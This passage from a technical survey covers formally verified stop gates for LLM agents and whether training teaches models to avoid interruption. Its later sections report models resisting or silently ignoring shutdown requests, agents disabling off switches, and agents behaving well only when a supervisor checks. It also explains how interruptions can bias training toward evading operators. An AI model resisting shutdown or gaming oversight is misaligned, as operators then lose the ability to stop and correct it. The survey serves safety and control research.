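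Esterel's tool for this is Xeve. The compiler turns the program into Boolean equations, which Xeve analyzes using data structures that represent many states at once, according to *XEVE*. A programmer adds an observer that emits an error signal, and Xeve checks whether the program can ever emit that signal. Xeve comes with the free Esterel v5 distribution, which is now old.

Newer tools for Lustre include Kind 2, which by default runs several methods in parallel, including k-induction and a search for counterexamples of limited length (*A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method*, 2024). After a successful proof, it can produce a certificate that other solvers can check (*Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types*, 2024), so an operator doesn't have to rely on Kind 2 alone. *The JKind Model Checker* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues,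 2017) presents a similar tool, which the aerospace company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota developed and which has industrial uses.

Lingua Franca also has a verifier, which derives a mathematical model from the program and checks it for a limited number of steps. It would suit a scaffold that already uses Lingua Franca.

Checking times vary widely. In Garoche and Pesin's teaching application, which runs Kind 2 on a server, students may wait a few seconds for a result. *On Implementing Real-time Specification Patterns Using Observers* (2016) reports a harder case, a vehicle model of about 1,000 lines of Lustre. JKind took about eight hours to prove three properties of the model's timing, scheduling and threads. A later run that reused the intermediate facts from the first took less than ten seconds. A team that checks its scaffold after every small change could benefit from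 reusing facts in the same way.

### Numbers and growing state spaces

A program with numeric variables can have infinitely many states, so some checkers ignore the numbers. They treat a comparison such as `spent > limit` as a free input that may be true or false at any time. Raymond explains that this adds possible runs but never removes any. A safety proof for the simplified program therefore also holds for the real one, but the checker may report errors that can't happen in the real one.

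Koblenc and Tyszberowicz's *Behavior-Preserving Abstraction of ESTEREL Programs* gives the example of a program that sets a variable to 1 and emits an error only if the variable differs from 1. Xeve reports that the error is possible, because it ignores the variable's value. Their remedy replaces each number with a set of ranges. For a motor whose cooling starts above a force of 270, the checker only needs the range that the force is in.

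The stop gate contains no numbers, so the problem doesn't affect it. A budget limit depends on numbers, which checkers such as Kind 2 can reason about directly. But Garoche and Pesin warn that model checkers often assume integers of unlimited size. Suppose a scaffold counts spending in millionths of a dollar in a signed 32-bit variable. After about $2,147, the counter overflows to a negative number and the agent can spend again, even though the checker has proved that it can't.

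The number of states is another obstacle. Khan repaired the frameworks' faulty pauses and cancellations with SoundGate, a small program that every action must ask for permission, and checked a model of it for different numbers of agent runs and actions per run:

| Runs | Actions per run | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 |
| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 |

The largest check took about 29 minutes on 16 threads. Adding a fourth run multiplied the number of states by 93. At the same rate, a fifth would produce about 7 billion states and take nearly two days to check. Khan avoided this limit with a separate proof by induction, which covers any number of runs and actions.

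The same approach works for sub-agents that a model requests while the scaffold is running. Lustre nodes can't call themselves, so a Lustre program can't contain an unlimited tree of sub-agents, but the proof doesn't need to include the agents. If every sub-agent *i* has its own request line and the gate computes `call_i = request_i and not stopped`, the induction is the same for each *i*, however many there are. The checker can treat the sub-agents' code as free inputs, just like the model's replies, so it only has to check a gate with one bit of memory instead of a scaffold with billions of states.

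### From Lustre to machine code

Premise 5, that the compiled program follows the semantics, depends on the compiler. Aircraft manufacturers use the qualified code generator in SCADE, an industrial tool based on a Lustre-like language. Certification authorities accept this code generator for safety-critical software. *A formally verified compiler for Lustre* (Bourke 2023, slides) lists the Airbus A340 and A380 among SCADE's applications and gives its certification as level A, the strictest in the aviation standard DO-178B. Qualification requires documented development and extensive testing, but not a mathematical proof that the compiler is correct.

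Vélus, a research compiler for Lustre, comes with such a proof. Its developers wrote the translation in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and connected it to CompCert, a verified C compiler. Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet state the main theorem in *Verified Compilation of Synchronous Dataflow with State Machines* (2023). Suppose Vélus compiles a program, the inputs have the right types, and the source program turns the input sequence *x* into the output sequence *y*. Then the machine code runs forever, alternately reading the next value of *x* and writing the next value of *y*.

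Their version also supports state machines with strong transitions, the counterpart of strong abort. The stop gate can use one:

```
automaton initially Running
  state Running do tool_call = request;
    unless stop then Stopped
  state Stopped do tool_call = false;
end
```

With this theorem, a proof that no output sequence violates the stop property also holds for the machine code. This is the strongest evidence for Premise 5, but the theorem is about Lustre. Rieg and Berry's work in Coq is a step towards a similar result for Esterel.

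The theorem doesn't cover programs with run-time errors. *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler* (Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet, 2025) gives the example of a program that divides 42 by a counter running down from 3. Unless something resets the counter, the program soon divides by zero. A scaffold that computes the average cost per call could also divide by zero before the first call, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing, including that the scaffold stops. The paper proves that the compiler's checks rule out every other kind of error in the core language, so only arithmetic and logical operations need separate attention. The gate has no division, and keeping other calculations in a separate program protects it from their errors.

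Another option is to check the output of each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct once. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) does this automatically for Copilot, a language for monitoring programs that was originally based on Lustre. Checking this way takes far less effort than a manual proof. It had trouble with floating-point numbers, but a gate can easily avoid them.

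### Computing the gate from the property

Controller synthesis computes a program from the property it must satisfy, so nobody has to write the gate and then prove it correct. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the theory in the 1980s. It divides events into those the controller can prevent and those it can't. In a scaffold, the controller can prevent a tool call but not a request from the model or a stop.

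The calculation resembles Raymond's backward search. It starts from the states that violate the property and adds every state from which uncontrollable events can cause a violation whatever the controller does. The controller then forbids every choice that leads into this set and allows everything else. Allowing everything else matters because a gate that blocks every call also satisfies the stop property.

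For this property, synthesis produces the gate above. It is more useful when the right restriction is less obvious. Suppose no tool may still be running ten instants after a stop, and some tools can't be killed. Synthesis works backwards from violations of this rule. A state is bad if a stop has just occurred and a tool that can't be killed has more than ten instants left. The state before it is also bad, because the controller can't prevent the stop from coming next. The synthesised gate therefore blocks long tools that can't be killed from the beginning, even if nobody has pressed stop.

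If the programmer mistakenly marks the stop as controllable, the calculation can satisfy the property by preventing stops. The agent can then continue to use long-running tools even though the property holds.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) applies a related idea to LLM agents. It reduces an agent's situation to one of finitely many states and computes which types of tool call are allowed in each. One action, HALT, hands control to a person and is always available unless the system is already unsafe. In the experiments with language models, the program blocks a forbidden call and prompts the model again, but halts if it has to block four calls in a row. The guarantee holds only if the simplified state contains everything relevant to what happens next. That is a strong assumption for an agent that works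 with open-ended text, and the stop gate doesn't depend on it.

### Theorems about LLM agents

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove guarantees for agents without using synchronous languages. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents an architecture in which agents only propose changes to a shared state. An ordinary program, the meta-agent, accepts a change only if the new state satisfies a list of rules. For example, if two agents share a budget of $100,000 and propose spending $45,000 and $60,000 at the same time, the meta-agent can accept only one proposal.

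Sterling's main theorem states that if the initial state satisfies the rules, so does every state the system can reach. The theorem holds for every possible sequence of model and tool replies, so the model plays the same role as the free input in the Lustre proof. Each rule can examine only one state at a time, so a programmer would add a `stopped` flag to the state to express the stop property.

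The theorem requires that the rules express what people want and that the surrounding software, including the sandbox, works. It covers changes to the shared state, but not the tool calls that agents may make while they prepare a proposal. If one of those tools can send an email, the rules don't prevent an agent from sending one. In the version with a human reviewer, the reviewer may break the rules, and all activity stops while the reviewer decides. Sterling wrote about 10% of the appendix that contains the proofs, and a language model wrote the rest. Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions, but the paper doesn't describe a machine check of the final proofs.

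Khan's SoundGate is the closest match to the stop property. After someone cancels a run, the gate blocks all later actions from that run, including those from leftover threads that the framework no longer tracks. Khan proved this for a mathematical model of the gate, then found no difference between the model and the Rust code over 12 million random operations. The work also uncovered two bugs, one of which let an action on hold go ahead twice if the agent resubmitted it without the approval requirement.

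The guarantee holds only if the gate checks every action before it runs. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block all network connections except the one to the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool fails with an error instead of bypassing the stop.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, deal with work that has already reached other companies' servers. In their example, an operator receives a confirmed cancellation, revokes the agent's password and sees its process exit, but a message in a remote queue can still turn a reservation into a booking. Checking each server separately isn't enough, because one server may report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty queue just before the message arrives.

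The protocol gives the agent's permission a version number and retires that version everywhere. Each server installs a barrier against the retired version and accounts for all the messages the server has sent and received. The protocol then reports that the agent can cause no further effects, that some work is still live, or that the answer is unknown. It never treats a timeout as success. The proofs assume that every relevant server takes part and reports correctly. If a server provides no evidence, the result is unknown. This protocol would be a better basis for the ALL_GONE signal than cancellation messages alone.

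*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) checks each tool call with a program in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. A permission can limit how often an agent may use a tool, and failed attempts count toward the limit. Unlike most of these systems, Agenra runs the verified functions themselves during each check, not a separate implementation of a verified model. But the proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time, while many scaffolds make them in parallel. The Python layer that passes calls to Lean is also unverified.

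*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that acts earlier, while the model is writing its output. It translates rules about the order of tool calls into logic and prevents the model from generating a call that would break them. Agents followed the rules in 100% of the tests. This method requires control over how the model generates text, whereas a gate works with any model.

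*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing agent safety and gives a less optimistic view of the field as a whole. In one test, only 24.8% to 34.2% of a model's translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In another, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

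The stop property avoids much of this difficulty. Its definition is one line long and doesn't need a model to translate it. The gate blocks every action, so it doesn't have to judge whether an action is safe. Other routes remain a danger only where Premise 1 fails.

### What remains in trust

Even with a verified gate and compiler, other parts of the system can break the guarantee. The table shows the evidence for each part and what an operator still has to trust.

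| Part | Available evidence | Still in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stop property | Review by people | That it expresses what the operator wants |
| Gate | Proof or model checker | The checker, unless another tool confirms its result |
| Compiler | Vélus's proof, or SCADE's qualification | Coq and the processor model, or the testing process |
| Host functions | Tests and code review | That they start no tools and leave the gate's memory alone |
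| Input and output code | Tests | That the button sets `stop` and only `tool_call` starts tools |
| Operating system and hardware | Tests and long use | That they run the program correctly |

Host functions need particular attention in the proof because programmers add them freely. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a language that PayPal uses for its agents. Its compiler detects undefined variables and circular dependencies before a workflow runs. But programmers can register their own functions, which can read and change the workflow's variables and call outside services. If a scaffold in such a language kept `stopped` as an ordinary variable, any of these functions could set it back to false. Running the gate as a separate process would prevent this if the functions had no other way to reach the tools.

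The input and output code is a less visible risk. Vélus's theorem relates the values that the machine code reads to the values it writes. It still holds if a loose cable or a programming mistake keeps the button press from reaching the program, in which case `stop` stays false and the agent continues. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves properties of agents' long-term memory in Lean, similarly notes that the proof checker confirms its formal statements but not that the formal model matches the deployed program.

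Some failures in the trusted parts don't break the stop property. Khan notes that a damaged or lost message usually means that permission isn't granted, so the action doesn't happen. The exceptions are faults that change the gate's answer, such as a library wrongly reporting that a run is not on the cancellation list.

If the operating system freezes or ends the whole scaffold, the stop property holds automatically, because a program that isn't running emits no tool calls. But it also sends no kill signals and starts no clean-up, so tools that are already running can continue. An operator who relies on the kill signals or clean-up also needs the bounded-response property, and no proof about the scaffold's code can guarantee that the computer keeps running it.

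## Whether training can teach a model to avoid interruption

The claim's sixth premise was that interruptions do not teach the model to act against them. Whether this is true depends on a separate training program, which may use the scaffold's records weeks later. Researchers have studied the question since 2016, mostly with agents far simpler than language models.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

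*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying a box is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, and sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. The average trip therefore earns 0.5, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended the interruptions to discourage the trips, but they did because training treated them as part of the task.

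Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. A policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *h*) of each action *a* after a history *h*. An interruption replaces it with a fixed policy π_INT, such as standing still. The interruption operator combines the two:

INT_θ(π)(*a* | *h*) = θ·*I*(*h*)·π_INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ·*I*(*h*))·π(*a* | *h*)

*I*(*h*) is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal. θ limits how often the interruption takes effect. If *I*(*h*) is 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with 90% probability and its own policy otherwise.

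An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not permanently change what it learns. More exactly, for any choice of *I* and π_INT, there must be a sequence of θ values rising to 1 such that the agent's own policy π becomes as good as the best policy for the task without interruptions:

*V*(π*) − *V*(π) → 0

Here π* is the best policy, and *V* is the expected future reward if no further interruptions occur. The agent should therefore end up acting as if nobody would interrupt it again.

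### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state example that earning the most reward under interruptions can conflict with this definition. In the first state, action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action *a* earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, *a* also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which earns nothing there. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

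Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing *b* is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, *a* is worth less than

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.75

An agent that maximises its actual reward therefore chooses *b* and never enters the state in which people can interrupt it.

Whether a learning algorithm falls into this trap depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) and update it after every step. If action *a* in state *s* earns *r* and leads to state *s′*, the new estimate moves towards one of these targets:

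- Q-learning: *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), the value of the best next action
- Sarsa: *r* + γ · *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next

γ is the discount, which is 0.5 in the example. When an interruption forces a bad action, Q-learning still uses the value of the best one. It learns that *a* is worth 2 and keeps choosing it. Sarsa includes the forced action in its average, so it learns to avoid the second state. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by drawing *a′* from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action.

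"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that an idealised agent can be made safely interruptible, even if it learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't by itself make an agent avoid interruptions. No computer could run the idealised agent, so the proof doesn't establish what happens in actual training.

The theorems require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so θ has to start below 1. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − *c′*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps. With *c′* = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is unacceptable for a stop button. But this schedule covers the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt the agent at every step. If operators press stop only occasionally, the agent can explore enough in the remaining steps even if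 every press works.

### Several agents learning together

Safe interruptibility becomes harder when several agents learn at once. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking even though his brakes still work.

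An agent could make a stop button unusable in the same way. If the agent always has a database operation half finished, an operator may hesitate to press stop even though the abort would work.

El Mhamdi and colleagues require that an agent's updates not depend on how likely interruptions are, given the current state, the actions and the existing estimates. Q-learning meets this condition if each agent can observe what all the others do. If agents observe only their own actions, it can fail to, because each agent learns from the others' interrupted behaviour without knowing that it was interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by removing interrupted observations from the training data, which requires a signal that identifies them. A scaffold could easily supply one by logging every STOP and HOLD. Their proof covers agents that keep their estimates in tables, so it doesn't carry over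 to sub-agents that share a language model.

### Agents whose actions are modified

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise interruptions to any case where the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to the standard reinforcement learning model, *P_A*(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent has policy π. This function can describe a stop button, a tool gate, a damaged robot arm or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

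An agent might avoid such modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where the modifications are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that it doesn't trigger them. Whether a learning algorithm has an incentive to do either depends on its objective.

One of their experiments tests both kinds of avoidance. An agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward to get one more point. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. The researchers also ran a version of the off-switch test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent has to cross a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stuck until the episode ends, unless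 it first takes a detour to a button that disables the interruptions.

| Algorithm | Behaviour in the supervision test | Reward | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits in both places, and the supervisor aborts | −3 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa (uses the policy's own next action) | Same as Q-learning | −3 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa (uses the action that took place) | Chooses the simulation and exploits there | 1 | Yes |
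| Evolution strategies (maximise total reward) | Chooses reality, is honest in the simulation and exploits in reality | 3 | Yes |

The rewards are for runs in which the agent gets the place it chose. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt write that the two algorithms with the lowest reward are arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

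Such differences depend on whether the algorithm's objective includes the effects of the modification. Earlier work had attributed them to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy), but Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores the interruptions.

Ignoring modifications also has a drawback. In another test, drinking whisky makes an agent's later actions partly random. The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore both kinds of modification. Similarly, an agent that acts as if nobody will ever stop it has no reason to save its work before an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions, for which the agent should prepare, may need a completely different solution.

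### Whether an abort matches the interruption operator

A strong abort sets the operator's θ to 1 and uses an interruption policy that takes no further action. This determines what the scaffold does, but whether the theorems apply also depends on how the training program records the stop.

Suppose an agent trained by Q-learning, without discounting, has one command left to run, which would earn a reward of 1. Operators stop half of its runs just before that command. The training program could record each of these stops in two ways:

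- As the end of the task, with a reward of 0. The action that led to this point then falls in value from 1 to 0.5, and the agent learns to avoid it.
- As a forced action, "do nothing", at a point where the agent could have continued. Q-learning then uses the value of the best available action, which is still 1, so the earlier action keeps its value.

Only the second record matches the interruption operator. Leike and colleagues make a similar distinction when they explain that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the interruption overrides the agent's action instead of trapping the agent in a cell. The same Esterel program and abort fit both records, so the scaffold's semantics can't determine which lesson the model learns.

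Suspension is less of a problem, because a run that continues after a hold usually reaches its normal end and earns its normal reward.

### Language models and policy gradients

Developers commonly train language models with policy gradients instead of a table of estimates. The training program samples several runs of a task, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that choices in high-scoring runs become more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely. Leike and colleagues classify policy gradients, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's analysis explains the difficulty, since a method that directly maximises total reward has an incentive to avoid anything that reduces it.

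A common form of this training compares each run with others on the same task. If run *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Six finish and get a reward of 1, and an operator interrupts the other two, which get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each finished run has an advantage of about +0.58 and each interrupted run about −1.73. The update pushes against everything the model did in an interrupted run, including the sensible steps before the stop, and does so three times as strongly as it favours each finished run.

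Operators stop runs in response to what they see, so the interrupted runs differ systematically from the others. Random stops would only add noise. Suppose the model works in small, visible steps in four of the eight runs and packs its work into one long command in the other four. Both styles would succeed if left alone, but the operator can interrupt only the visible runs and stops two of them. The visible runs then have an average advantage of −0.58 and the packed runs +0.58. The model learns to give operators fewer chances to interrupt, although nobody meant to reward that.

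This example is a calculation, not an experiment, and the size of the effect depends on how often operators interrupt runs that developers later use for training. This pressure can arise if developers train on records from daily use, but not if they train only on runs in which nobody can press stop.

### Leaving the interrupted runs out

The obvious remedy is to exclude interrupted runs from the update. In the example, this leaves six runs, each with a reward of 1. Every reward equals the mean, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages any run, and the model isn't pushed towards packed commands.

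But excluding runs can introduce a bias of its own, as Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote. Suppose a model can solve a task carefully or take a risky shortcut. Three of its four careful runs succeed and one fails. Two of its four shortcut runs succeed, and the operator stops the other two after noticing something going wrong.

| Treatment of interrupted runs | Average advantage, careful | Average advantage, shortcut |
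|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Left out | −0.22 | +0.45 |

The operator interrupted the shortcuts that were going wrong, so leaving out the interrupted runs removes the evidence against taking the shortcut. The remaining shortcuts all succeeded, which makes the shortcut look better than careful work.

Excluding interrupted runs also gives the model an incentive to seek interruptions. The failed careful run has an advantage of about −2.24, while an interrupted run has no effect. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by provoking a stop whenever a task was going badly. Leike and colleagues give a related warning about their safety measure, which counts an agent's reward only in uninterrupted runs. The measure can fail if the agent knows in advance whether someone will interrupt it, and could introduce a bias if developers used it as a training objective.

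A standard statistical correction is to give more weight to finished runs that were likely to be interrupted. If a run had a 50% chance of continuing, it counts twice. This works for random stop drills, in which the developer knows the probabilities. It doesn't work if operators stop every failing shortcut, because then there are no finished examples of failing shortcuts to give more weight to. The requirement that θ stay below 1 during learning has a similar purpose.

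Leike and colleagues mention another proposal, to continue the interrupted run in a simulation. A coding agent's developer could copy the files into a closed environment, let the run finish there and use its final reward. This removes both biases if the copy is realistic enough. Simulation is harder for an agent that sends emails, because the replies would have to be invented.

None of these methods by itself deals with the reason for the stop. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct, so the model has nothing to learn from an interruption. But a coding agent's reward may only measure whether the program passes its tests, and the operator may have pressed stop because the agent was deleting someone's folder. The model should learn from the deletion, so a developer can have reviewers penalise it wherever it occurs, including in runs that nobody stopped, while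 giving no penalty for the stop itself.

A run that reaches a length or time limit, like one that an operator stops, can be given a reward of 0 or excluded from training. A training program that handles all unfinished runs alike will apply its rule for time limits to operator stops too, so the log should record why each run ended.

### Influence over the decision to press stop

An abort determines what happens once STOP is present, but an agent might still influence whether anyone presses the button. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) therefore asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents satisfying some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. In one of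 the theorems, such an agent will act to prevent the press if it expects a better result without it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out how a request affects the agent. Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to stop can make an agent expect worse results from continuing, and an agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply. This is a good reply for an agent that has already received a request, but it is weaker for influence before the request, such as a reassuring progress report that keeps the operator from asking. The operator's screen should therefore show actions from the scaffold's own log, not only the model's account of them.

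A model can also adapt to interruptions without any training, by reading about them in its context. If the history says that the user stopped the last run after a long list of small steps, the model might use fewer and larger steps in the next one. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a similar reaction. After a message that the token budget was almost used up and that it should stop, the model Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

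A scaffold that keeps the stop signal out of the model's context can reduce the risk that training teaches the model to avoid interruption. But if the user later continues the conversation, the context may need to show that the work is incomplete, and the programmer has to decide how much to reveal.

### How models respond to a request to stop

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some models interfered with shutdown in tests. Thorstad gives four reasons not to treat this as strong evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The tests involved no significant harm, they covered a single kind of task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the interference. The fourth is a finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that clearer instructions removed the effect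 entirely in three leading models.

These objections are a reasonable reply to claims about existential catastrophe, but Premise 6 requires much more than the absence of catastrophic resistance. If a model complies only when its instructions are sufficiently clear, its compliance depends on someone having written them well. Still, the finding means that a model that resists is more likely to be trying to finish its assigned task than acting on a general wish to survive.

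Biyani and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026. They inserted a request to stop into recorded agent conversations and logged the model's next response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which would confirm that the operator had sent it. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 conversations, 63,000 tests in total. The conversations came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two benchmarks of computer tasks, and from SWE-chat, a set of real sessions with developers.

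Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check, with one point per conversation and request. In another test, they hid 32 fake stop requests per model in files and other data, and the right response was to continue. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
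|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't verify stop requests has to guess which ones are genuine. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a fake request but ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones, while Gemini usually obeyed both. A stop button connected to the scaffold avoids this problem because STOP arrives as a separate input, which text in a file can't produce.

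On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed the request. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the conversation to 1.2% in the last. Training that rewards finished tasks could explain this, but the study didn't examine how the models were trained. In the runs without the signature check, 77% of the models' non-compliant responses were silent, meaning the model neither stopped nor said it was postponing or refusing.

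The models may have recognised some of the tests. Two other models scored how much the conversations looked like an evaluation, and the average was about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark conversations, compared with 0.79 for SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant. Low failure rates therefore support only the part of Premise 6 that concerns obeying a request.

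### Training for indifference to shutdown

A developer can train a model to have no preference about when it is shut down, instead of removing the incentives that interruptions create. Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. It should prefer the best of the short runs and the best of the long runs, but have no preference between short and long, which here means choosing between them at random.

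Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tested a reward function for this purpose on simple agents in gridworlds, small worlds made of square cells. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. An agent in their gridworlds collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same world many times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

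*r* = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) · *c*/*m*

Here λ is a constant below 1, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of long runs, and the first factor reduces the reward for repeating a run length.

For example, let λ be 0.9 and suppose there are two lengths. If the agent chose the long run in both of the first two rounds, a perfect long run in the third earns 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, while a perfect short run earns 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose each length with 50% probability. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as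 possible for each.

Random choice in a gridworld matters less than whether a model would pay to influence its shutdown. A later online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this with written scenarios. The following numbers are made up but have the same structure:

| Option | Short run | Long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 50% chance, score 10 | 50% chance, score 40 | 25 |
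| Pay to make shutdown later | 10% chance, score 8 | 90% chance, score 36 | 33.2 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will make both the shorter and the longer run worse in order to make the longer one more likely. An indifferent agent won't, because it places no value on that change in likelihood.

The researchers trained two small open models on 2,048 prompts about choosing between runs, then tested them on 500 scenarios of this new kind:

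| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of scenarios in which influencing shutdown is the likeliest choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

The models had never trained on scenarios with uncertain shutdown times, so the result is some evidence that the training generalises. But an average probability of 0.30 is still far too high for a safety guarantee. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the prompts offered the option of influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often the model chose it from 91% to 47%. Llama-3.1 also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved the outcome in both the short and the long run, which is a broader reluctance than the researchers intended. All of these experiments used multiple-choice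 questions and models much weaker than those that run current agents.

Thorstad's main objection is that the method can make an agent less useful. Suppose pressing the delay button lets an agent collect a thousand coins instead of two. An indifferent agent still presses it only half the time, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score because each run is compared only with others of the same length. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and doubts that the evidence for shutdown resistance justifies them. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They rely on Thornley's argument that the agent could still do good work in uncertain environments, where it would act as if it couldn't change its chance of being shut down.

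A scaffold could reduce this drawback by setting the length of a run in code. If the operator gives a task two hours, the agent doesn't have to choose between a short run and a long one, and its indifference matters only when it might otherwise try to get more time. The drawback remains for tasks where the agent should ask for more time.

According to a reply in the discussion of the online version, the preference structure alone also doesn't keep an agent from creating sub-agents that would be useful however long the run lasts. Exact copies would share the agent's indifference, according to the same reply, and the agent would not give anything up to hide them. If the scaffold runs every sub-agent inside the operator's abort, a stop ends them all, however they were trained.

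## What simpler mechanisms already guarantee

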